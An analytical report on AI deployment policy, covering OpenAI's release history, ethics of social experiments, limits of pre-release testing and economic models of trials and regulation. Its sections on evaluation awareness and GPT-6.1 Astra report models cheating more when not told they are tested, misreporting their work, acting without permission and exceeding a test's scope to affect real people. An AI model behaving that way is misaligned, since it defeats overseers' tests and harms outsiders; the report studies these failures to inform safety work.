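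OpenAI also limited the length of GPT-3's output, because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long articles by hand. When it tried longer texts in a pilot study, it found that the limit had little effect on how often users broke its rules. Staff came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk. This is close to Wildavsky's point, because the company had prepared for the threat it expected and needed a trial to find out that the safeguard did little.

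The review is good evidence that real use reveals things that staff have not imagined. But it is OpenAI's account of its own work, it gives no figures on misuse beyond "hundreds", and the company admits it was slow to deal with some cases for which it had no clear policy. OpenAI also learned these lessons while access was restricted. GPT-3 began as a private trial, and OpenAI kept a waiting list until it felt more confident that it could detect misuse. The episode therefore supports learning from real users, but it doesn't show that this requires a hundred million users.

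### The dispute over GPT-2

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI presented its handling of GPT-2 as a product of its old outlook, in which it treated current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Brundage, who had left the company, accused it of rewriting history. Nolan reports that Brundage had been closely involved in the GPT-2 decision and considered it fully consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned each time. Brundage also denied that this approach had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

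In its 2019 posts, OpenAI made the final release depend on what happened after the earlier ones, which supports Brundage's account of the procedure. OpenAI's motive is less clear. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review at the time that if the field ever built AGI, it would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating them. So the release of GPT-2 was partly practice for AGI, as the 2025 statement implies, though people can practice for AGI without expecting it to arrive suddenly.

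OpenAI may have softened the disputed passage. Mowshowitz quotes a version in which the company "didn't release the model", but the version now on its website reads "initially didn't release". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since partly agreed with both sides. In *Our principles* (2026), he calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

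The argument about GPT-2, though the model is obsolete, matters because it affects who bears the burden of proof. Brundage thought the statement made concerns seem alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence the company would "just keep shipping". GPT-2's apparent harmlessness doesn't settle whether the caution was excessive. If experts in 2019 had put the chance of serious misuse at one in twenty, they would have expected none to occur but might still have thought a nine-month delay worthwhile.

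### The economic case against precaution

Other opponents of precaution make arguments that don't depend on release making AI safer. "Permissionless innovation", a phrase popularised by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, means that people should be free to try new technologies by default. Governments would deal with problems as they arise, unless someone makes a compelling case beforehand that the harm will be serious. European business leaders proposed a milder "innovation principle" in 2013 as a counterweight to the precautionary principle. Under it, lawmakers would consider the effect on innovation whenever they plan a precautionary rule.

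AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) warns that precaution can distort regulators' priorities, serve as an excuse for protectionism and stifle innovation. It also argues that regulators designed their risk rules for older "big data" systems, and that models such as ChatGPT work too differently for those rules to manage their risks well. AEI therefore prefers rules for particular applications. For example, a medical regulator might set terms for a chatbot that advises patients, and no one would have to approve the underlying model.

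Different facts would weaken the economic case for release and OpenAI's safety argument. If a provider released a model and kept no record of how people used it, the provider would learn almost nothing, so the safety argument would give little reason for the release. A believer in permissionless innovation could still point to the useful products. If a trial with a thousand users would reveal every danger that a full release would, a provider that wanted only to learn would choose the trial, but someone making the economic case would object to making everyone else wait. Economists have modelled this choice between a limited trial and a full release.

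### An experiment without consent

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". He thinks no other industry could get away with this.

That last claim is too strong. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it, and considers introducing any such technology a social experiment. Google's camera glasses were experimental in this sense, but a bridge of a familiar design is not. It is difficult to say when such a social experiment is acceptable.

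Medical researchers normally need each subject's informed consent. Van de Poel doubts that this can work for technology. It may be impossible to identify everyone a new product will affect, and requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. People also can't be informed about risks that nobody yet knows. Van de Poel therefore turns to the broader principles of medical ethics, compares three codes on research with human subjects, and derives sixteen conditions.

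| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits.<br>2. Someone monitors the risks while respecting privacy.<br>3. Those in charge can adapt or stop the experiment, and are willing to.<br>4. They contain the risks as far as is reasonable.<br>5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more.<br>6. The set-up is flexible and avoids lock-in.<br>7. The experiment does not undermine resilience. |
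| Doing good | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits.<br>9. Responsibilities are clear. |
| Respecting autonomy | 10. The subjects know about the experiment.<br>11. Democratically legitimate bodies have approved it.<br>12. The subjects can influence it.<br>13. They can withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection or particularly benefit.<br>15. The distribution of hazards and benefits is fair.<br>16. Harm is reversible or, failing that, the victims get compensation. |

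Van de Poel accepts that stronger moral reasons can override any of these conditions, which are not a checklist. But they make the complaint about consent more precise. A company that tests its chatbot, monitors it and can switch it off partly meets the first four. ChatGPT's rapid spread after its launch does not fit well with the condition of scaling up deliberately.

This framework replaces individual consent with democratic approval, the condition that commercial releases most plainly fail to meet. Even a provider that follows the EU's Code of Practice only sends the AI Office a report. Altman also writes that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions about AI on their own.

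The freedom to withdraw can also mean little in practice. Users can close their accounts, but people affected by an AI system they don't use may have no way to withdraw. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where employees can rarely refuse to use software that a manager has bought.

Some philosophers question whether "experiment" is the right word. According to *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection on the ethics of new technologies, Hansson distinguishes experiments from mere observation, and Kroes argues that scientific control loses its usual meaning in a whole society. A company that changes its chatbot for everyone at once and then reads the complaints has no comparison group, so calling this an experiment may make its treatment of the public sound worse than it is and overstate what the company learns.

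Supporters of early release reply that delay also hurts people who never agreed to it. For example, hospital patients could be harmed if criminals shut down the hospital's computers through a flaw that an unreleased model would have found. This is a serious argument for giving the model to the people who maintain such systems, but a weaker one for releasing it to everyone on the same day. Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, and believes there is little time to secure critical computer systems. He also warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness.

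Some also argue that tests without real users are misleading. In its 2022 review, OpenAI found that academic test sets often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing. Some measured only one kind of harm, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped many kinds together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although people used the model to write free text. A regulator who relied on these tests could have blocked a harmless model or approved a dangerous one.

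Van de Poel would agree that anticipation has limits, which is why he accepts social experiments at all. But his framework requires developers to try other reasonable means first, and the other fifteen conditions still apply even when real users are needed.

### Who decides what the company learns

A provider that learns from deployment also earns money from it, and many critics doubt that the two motives can be separated. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on the long-term risks of very powerful AI, left in 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mowshowitz agrees that releasing models currently does more good than harm, but sees the case for iterative deployment as mainly a business one that happens to coincide with the safety case; if so, the two may later diverge.

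OpenAI's 2022 review offers some evidence that safety and commercial value go together. Developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, over the original, even though the project began as safety research rather than as a commercial product. OpenAI acknowledges in the same review that the two won't always go together, because more powerful systems often take longer to evaluate, which delays profits, and what benefits a customer can harm everyone else. It gives the example of automated copywriting, which can help the people who publish the text while lowering the quality of the information available to others.

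Commercial pressure can also affect which harms an AI company hears about. When a chatbot refuses a reasonable request, paying customers complain and some leave, so the company finds out quickly. Someone who follows bad medical advice on a website may not know that one of the company's customers used a chatbot to write it. Unless the company pays people to look for that kind of harm, it is likely to learn much more about excessive caution than about harm to outsiders.

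A company also controls the evidence. In September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the company about changes he thought would make abuse harder to detect and investigate. He said OpenAI appeared to be putting performance and profit first, and called for mandatory independent audits.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an academic report, recommends that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the provider, decide who gets early access to a model. Auditors chosen by a provider may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. A board could reduce that fear and bring in people who would use the model in ways the provider had not considered.

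OpenAI itself now calls for more than learning from release. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, commits the company to pushing for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The assessment would then happen before there is a finished model to release. Ideally the documents would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and expects that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

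## Why do some harms appear only once a system is in use?

A safety case written before release can rely only on what testers have seen. Testers spend a few weeks with one version of a model, in a setting they have built. The public then uses it for months, in homes and offices, often with software the testers never tried. Some harms arise from these differences, so even competent testers can miss them. This is partly why, as Bengio and colleagues warn, a test that finds no problems does not mean that the risk is low.

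A harm may be too rare to show up in testing, or may build up only over long use. It may depend on users changing their habits, on other tools and systems, or on a later change to the model. The model may also behave better when its input looks like a test.

### Rare events

Suppose testers hold 10,000 conversations with a new chatbot and none of them does any harm. Let *p* be the chance that a conversation is harmful. If the conversations are independent, the chance of finding no harm in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only one time in twenty:

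(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a test finds no harmful conversations, dividing 3 by the number of conversations tested gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate of harm, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". For 10,000 conversations, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If people hold a billion conversations a week with the chatbot, up to about 300,000 of them could be harmful and still be consistent with the test result.

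That number is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. The testers would need three million conversations without harm to lower the bound to 1,000 harmful conversations a week. They would need three billion, as many as the public holds in three weeks, to lower it to one a week. Nobody can read that many transcripts, so another model would have to grade them, and its mistakes would limit what the testers could conclude.

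A chatbot might give a dangerous answer about mixing two medicines once in every million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of including such an answer. If people had a billion conversations with the chatbot each week, it would give about 1,000 such answers a week.

### Test conversations and real ones

The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, which they almost never are. According to OpenAI, developers generally test with a mixture of synthetic prompts, prompts written by people, and real prompts that staff picked for their difficulty. Real users mix languages, ask incomplete questions and return to a subject the next day.

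Choosing difficult prompts can help testers. Suppose that one real conversation in 10,000, or 100,000 a week, comes from someone who is thinking about suicide. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about one such conversation, so testers would learn almost nothing about this group. If they instead write 1,000 realistic conversations of this kind and the chatbot handles them all well, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3 in 1,000, or about 300 of the 100,000 conversations each week.

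Testers can check in advance only for dangers they have thought of. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a study of AI in policing, Relins and Birks (2026) point out that nobody can assume an overall test will find the others. Harm also depends on the setting. A model's summary that leaves out a speaker's hesitation hardly matters in the minutes of a meeting, but it could mislead a court if the speaker was a witness. Tests can mislead even where success should be easy to measure. Relins and Birks cite research on programming tasks in which code that passed the automatic checks was often still unfit for use.

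OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which staff remove identifying details from people's conversations with a recent model, keep the earlier part of each conversation fixed, and let the new model continue it. OpenAI reports that the results have exposed gaps in its usual tests and informed decisions about deployment.

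This seems a real improvement, but it depends on conversations people had with an earlier release, so it is partly a form of learning from deployment. It also leaves out whatever people will ask only after they discover what the new model can do.

### Long use and users who adapt

Many tests score one conversation at a time, but one person may have thousands. If one conversation in 10,000 contains seriously bad advice, someone who has ten conversations a day has about a 31% chance of receiving such advice within a year.

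Other harms build up because each conversation depends on the ones before it. A lonely man might talk to a chatbot every evening and, after six months, no longer answer his friends' calls. Every reply could be kind, and a tester who read any one transcript would find nothing wrong with it. A study that followed real people would take the same six months. Excessive flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in 2025, is similar because a single compliment does little damage. Long tasks create a related difficulty for AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own), as OpenAI found with the long-running internal model it paused in 2026.

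People also change how they use a product as they get to know it. Relins and Birks note that a new use of general-purpose AI requires only writing a prompt, so a model that drafts a police officer's emails can also summarise a witness statement. Suppose the officer checks the first twenty summaries against the recordings, finds them accurate and stops checking. The model hasn't changed, but a mistake in the hundredth summary now goes into the case file unnoticed.

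People who want to misuse a model also adapt. When it refuses a request, they try other wordings, and anyone who finds one that works can post it online. A test team of fifty people can't try as many wordings as a million users.

Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that harm can arise from how people, firms and AI systems respond to one another, even if no component is defective and no single decision is wrong. The idea is plausible, but Paz supports it mainly by analogy with students who drop out of university, and offers no measurements of harm from AI.

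### Other tools and later changes

A model that can only write text is less dangerous than the same model with a web browser and a password. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned this when it asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network while also giving it access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models, so the figure does not predict how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

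AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming, including tighter controls on internet access and monitoring during the tests. A fully realistic test can show what a model does with real tools, which a sealed test misses, but it can also hurt people who never agreed to take part, just as a release can.

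Even a realistic test covers only some of the products that other companies will build with a model. Wang and colleagues argue that evaluators who examine a model on its own cannot adequately identify concrete harms, because these depend on the combination of the model and its setting. They therefore criticise S.B. 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before making a model publicly available, whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling critical harm.

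The criticism is stronger for harms that depend heavily on how a system is used, such as discrimination by an employer's hiring tool. It is weaker for a model that gives competent help with a biological weapon, which is dangerous in almost any product. Wang and colleagues themselves accept rules about a model's technical properties as a last resort, if the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.

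Models also change after release. A business can fine-tune a model, or train it further on new examples, without knowing how the provider built it, and the provider may not know what the business wants it for. Wang and colleagues warn that such changes are often unpredictable, and that one model can behave very differently on what looks like the same task. Suppose a debt collector fine-tunes a polite model on transcripts of the calls that recovered the most money, and the model starts threatening people. The provider's test results were accurate, but they came from the model before it was fine-tuned. The same problem arises when the provider updates its own chatbot, since the 10,000 clean conversations came from the previous version.

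### Models that suspect a test

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers often look for it in the model's written reasoning. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

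AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

The figures come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend, and not all of them are rising. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found explicit awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop is only partly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

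A model can also consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic has looked for a link between awareness and behaviour in Mythos 5.2's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator examines each transcript of an automated audit with tools that read this activity, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness was linked to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much, and cheema reasonably objects that readers need this to interpret the audit.

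A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that gave it an obvious chance to do so. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they held more widely, an easily recognised test would understate Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold.

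Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially if the description was correct and worsened them if the description was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

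These results may be compatible with the cheating experiment, because the extra line given to Fable 5.2 revealed both that there was a test and that the benchmark measured behaviour. But the models and tasks were different, so this is only a possible explanation.

A model's ability to recognise tests also makes estimates of rare harms less reliable. The rule of three assumes that harm is as likely in use as in the test, and a larger test doesn't help if the model can recognise every conversation in it as a test. Replaying real conversations should help, because they contain fewer of the contrived details that reveal a test.

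### The problems that tests found in GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite these weaknesses, tests before release do find serious problems. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

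OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model because it had become worse than its predecessor in two ways, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was not always honest about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

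Tests are good at finding such faults if they are common. If a model misreports its work in one task out of fifty, the chance of seeing no misreporting in 200 test tasks is less than 2%. OpenAI could also compare the model with its predecessor, so its staff didn't have to decide from scratch how much dishonesty was too much.

No one can know how much harm the release would have done. The models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved better in real use than in tests, so some of the faults might have been less common among real users. Cancelling the release also deprived users of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI could reverse that decision later, while some harms to users cannot be undone.

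### What better testing can reach

Better tests before release could reveal some of the harm from each mechanism, but they would miss more of it for some mechanisms than for others.

| Mechanism | What better testing can reach | What only use reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Dangers that testers have thought of, if they write many realistic conversations about them | Dangers that nobody listed and that occur once in millions of conversations |
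| Harm that builds up | Patterns in long simulated conversations, and early effects on volunteers | Effects on people's health, work and relationships over months or years |
| Users who adapt | Known ways around refusals, and how soon volunteers stop checking answers | New purposes, new ways around refusals, and habits that form around the product |
| Combination with other tools or systems | Common tools, in a sealed copy of the real setting | Combinations that other companies build later |
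| Changes after release | The provider's own updates, if it repeats the tests each time | Fine-tuning by others, especially of models with open weights |
| Models that suspect a test | Some of the difference, through replayed conversations and study of the model's internal activity | Whether good behaviour continues when nothing suggests a test |

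## When is a limited trial better than waiting or full release?

Even if some harms can be discovered only through use, a provider can choose how many people to expose at first. It could release a new capability to everyone, hold it back, or let a small group use it before deciding whether to release it more widely. Whether a limited trial is the best choice depends mostly on how likely it is to reveal the harm and whether the harm would affect people outside the trial.

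### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot can now give detailed medical advice, and its provider thinks there is a 10% chance that this capability is harmful. A full release is worth +100 if the capability is harmless and −2,000 if it is harmful. The expected value of a full release is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = 90 − 200 = −110.

A ban is worth 0, so it is better than a full release.

Now suppose the provider first tries the capability on 1% of its users. All gains and losses during the trial are a hundredth of the full amounts, so the trial costs 1.1 on average:

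0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1.

If the capability is harmful, the trial detects the harm 90% of the time, and it never finds harm in a harmless capability. The provider drops the capability if the trial finds harm and otherwise releases it to everyone.

| After the trial | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability is harmless and everyone gets it | 0.90 | +100 | +90 |
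| It is harmful and the provider stops | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| It is harmful, the trial misses this, and everyone gets it | 0.01 | −2,000 | −20 |

The total is +70. Running the trial takes away 1.1, so the plan is worth +68.9. The gain comes entirely from being able to change course, which economists call "option value".

If the trial detects harm with probability *d*, the plan beats a ban when

90 − 200 × (1 − *d*) − 1.1 > 0, that is, when *d* > 0.5555.

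So the trial is worth running only if it would detect a harmful capability more than about 56% of the time. At 50% detection, a clean result lowers the chance of harm only from 10% to 5.3%. With these stakes, release makes sense only below 4.8% (100 divided by 2,100), so the provider should hold the capability back anyway and loses the 1.1 used on the trial. False alarms matter less here. If the trial wrongly flagged a harmless capability one time in five, the plan would lose 18 and still be worth 50.9.

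The result changes completely if the provider cannot contain the harm. Suppose a harmful capability does its full damage even during the trial, as it might if one participant could copy a dangerous model and pass it on. The plan is then worth

0.9 × (1 + 100) − 0.1 × 2,000 = 90.9 − 200 = −109.1.

A limited trial is almost as bad as a full release if the damage happens before anyone can act on what the trial finds. Better detection would not help in that case.

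The calculation so far assumes that the trial causes no delay. Suppose instead that the delay reduces the value of releasing a harmless capability after the trial from 100 to 90. If *p* is the chance of harm, the trial plan is worth 91 − 311*p*, and an immediate release is worth 100 − 2,100*p*. Immediate release is then best if *p* is below about 0.5%, a ban is best if *p* is above about 29%, and the trial is best in between.

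### Permit, monitor or prohibit

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) derives three similar zones from signal detection theory, a method for deciding how much evidence to require before acting. A regulator divides the expected cost of wrongly blocking something harmless by the expected cost of wrongly allowing something harmful. In the paper's example, these costs are 90 and 200, so the ratio is 0.45. The regulator should prohibit the innovation without waiting for better evidence if the ratio is low enough, permit it at once if the ratio is high enough, and wait and monitor if the ratio is in between.

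The width of the middle zone depends on how well current science can tell harmful from harmless. If the evidence is no better than chance, the zone disappears, and the regulator should prohibit at any ratio below 1 and permit at any ratio above it. Kaivanto thinks this helps to explain why debates about AI polarise. People who distrust the science treat it as uninformative, so they support either prohibition or permission, depending on their own estimate of the losses.

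This also provides a rationale for regulatory sandboxes, which limit the number of users and the duration so that wrongly allowing something does little harm while the regulator learns. But Kaivanto doubts that the argument works for general-purpose AI. Calculating the ratio requires listing the possible uses and how much harm each could do, and for a general-purpose model that list has no end. The theory could support a sandbox for a particular medical chatbot, but a sandbox for the underlying model would need a different justification.

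A regulator can cap the number of users without knowing everything they will do. The cap limits the damage if harm grows with the number of users, as it does with bad medical advice, but it gives much less protection if a single user could cause a catastrophe.

### How much a small trial reveals

The example assumes a 90% detection rate. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that the chance of noticing harm equals the share of possible use that takes place, so a 1% trial would have a 1% chance of detecting it. Under that assumption, no trial in the example would beat a ban. Even a trial with everyone, which would be certain to reveal the harm, would mean losing 110 to gain information worth 90.

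By contrast, the main model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) assumes that a test on a tiny group reveals as much as a test on the whole population. In an extension, the chance of learning anything is (*n* / *k*)<sup>*a*</sup>, where *n* is the number of participants and *k* is the number needed to make learning certain. When *a* is close to zero, a handful of participants is enough. When *a* is greater than one, small tests rarely reveal anything, and a developer that tests at all does best to test with *k* participants.

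Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. In the earlier example, a chatbot gives a dangerous answer about mixing medicines once in a million conversations. If it has a hundred million users, a 1% trial includes a million people. If each has ten conversations a week, the trial will produce about ten such answers in the first week, and the chance of none is less than one in 20,000. The trial doesn't need more users, but someone still has to recognise the answers as dangerous.

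Other harms depend on how many people use the product. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that looks harmless at first but changes how people behave once it is widely used. Likewise, a trial with one pupil in a hundred can't show what happens to a school when nobody writes their own essays. Running the trial in a few whole schools, instead of with the same number of pupils spread across the country, would help, but it would still miss how universities and employers respond.

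*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a later article for a general audience, recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development. This advice is sensible for harms like the bad medical answer, but it fits less well with a model in which a small experiment detects almost nothing.

### Learning by waiting

Waiting is safer than a trial if evidence about a technology's risks arrives whether or not anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence arrives this way. In their model, a new technology raises growth and can spread to every sector, but it may lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a random time, regardless of how widely people use the technology, so each year without one is mild evidence that none is coming. When a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have adopted the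 technology cannot switch back.

The best policy is to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speeding up as confidence grows. In one illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, it would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to give it up. The chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 13% after ten years without one, and to about 3% after forty. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology's productivity grows by 2.6% a year.

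If it grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. This result applies only where the possible damage is large, and where it is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

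The assumption about learning matters more than the numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, though they acknowledge that early use might speed up learning. The assumption is reasonable for flaws that researchers can find in a laboratory, but if a harm appears only in use, a regulator may learn very little about it from another year without users.

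Waiting can also help if people use the time to make the technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable models and safety research. The numbers come from a forecasting group's judgements, including a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development continues at full speed. To keep the monthly risk below a chosen ceiling, the company would first need to do the equivalent of about 17 months of safety research using all its computing power. It could also take no more than 30 months in total, or a rival might overtake it. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as the forecasters' judgements imply, the company could not meet both limits. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a promise that a pause will improve safety is hard to check in advance.

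### When a release cannot be reversed

Option value is largest when only one of the two choices is permanent. Kaivanto cites a 1974 analysis by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher of whether to develop a wilderness. Because a developer who waits can still build next year but can't restore the wilderness after building, waiting can be right even when building looks slightly better on today's evidence.

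Learning from use is riskier when an AI release is permanent. Gans compares releases that a regulator can and cannot reverse, and learning from use with learning in a laboratory. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the amount released in the first of two periods. In the table, optimists would release the technology on present evidence and pessimists would not.

| | Reversible release | Irreversible release |
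|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Release more | Optimists release less; pessimists may release some |
| Learning in a laboratory | No change | Optimists release less; pessimists make no change |

To illustrate the top row, suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, also does damage of 5 per period. The chance of harm is 22%, and benefits and damage in the second period count 90% as much as those in the first. Without learning, nobody should use the technology, because its expected net benefit per period is 1 − 0.22 × 5, or −0.1. If use reveals any harm and the regulator can reverse the release, the regulator should release the technology to everyone. The expected loss in the first period is 0.1, but there is a 78% chance that the technology is safe and brings its benefit again in the second, so the expected total is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.78, or about +0.6.

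If the release is permanent, the best choice in Gans's model is to give the technology to about 44% of people, and the gain shrinks to about 0.06. Wider use would reveal more about the technology, but if it proved harmful, more people would be stuck with it. This is the strongest case for a limited release in any of these models, though 44% of the population is not a small trial.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a treatment is approved. Anyone arguing from irreversibility therefore has to consider what becomes permanent under each option, including doing nothing.

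### An adjustable speed limit

A company usually knows more about its own system than a regulator does, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than the public. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) looks for a rule that works well even when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn. In the paper's model, evidence comes from both more use of the technology and the passage of time, and nobody can reverse an increase in scale.

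Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period that depends on the evidence so far. For example, a regulator might allow 1% of users in January and 5% in March, but hold the figure at 1% if there are reports of serious harm. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology up if it were in charge and had only its own information. It sets the cap at that level.
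2. If the company knows nothing more than the regulator, it goes up to the cap, and the public gets the path that the regulator would have chosen.
3. If the company stays below the cap, it has learned something worrying or thinks it soon may. Because the company is keener to expand than the public should be, anything that makes the company hesitate is also a good reason for the public to want less.

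The public therefore does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the project itself. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule offers a better worst-case guarantee, and that this is the only such rule the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

A hard cap matters because the absence of disaster can be misleading. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer that becomes slightly more confident with each step that goes well. It stays just optimistic enough to continue, even when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Without a cap, the public's losses can be unlimited.

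The policy with the best worst-case guarantee may not give the best result on average, and a regulator that sets the cap badly could hold back a harmless technology for years. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to enforce them. They also think, in hindsight, that the 2023 call to pause training of the most powerful models was premature.

### Why a company may skip the trial

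In the worked example, the provider runs the trial because it counts the whole loss of 2,000, which a real company may not do. Suppose a company keeps the full benefit of 100 but can pay at most 500 in compensation before going bankrupt. A full release is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = +40 to the company, although it is worth −110 to society. Unlimited liability would not solve the problem if the company were too optimistic. If it believed the chance of harm was 2% rather than 10%, it would expect to gain 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 2,000 = 58 from a full release.

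Guerreiro and colleagues analyse both problems and originally concluded that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough to achieve the best outcome for society. A 2024 revision explains that approval is difficult because a developer decides how novel its system will be before the regulator sees it. The regulator would like to announce that it will reject any design that is too risky, but once the developer has spent the money, it makes sense to test the system and approve it if the results are good. The developer expects this and makes the system too novel, because other people will bear part of the remaining risk.

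Liability gives the developer a reason to think about those people earlier. In the 2023 version, mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap, even if the developer's liability was limited. The worked example suggests why the combination helps. Before a test, the company faces a one-in-ten chance of paying 500. Once a test has revealed harm, that payment is certain, so the company has a much stronger reason to stop. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses a separate model and finds that liability after the event works better than restrictions in advance in many scenarios.

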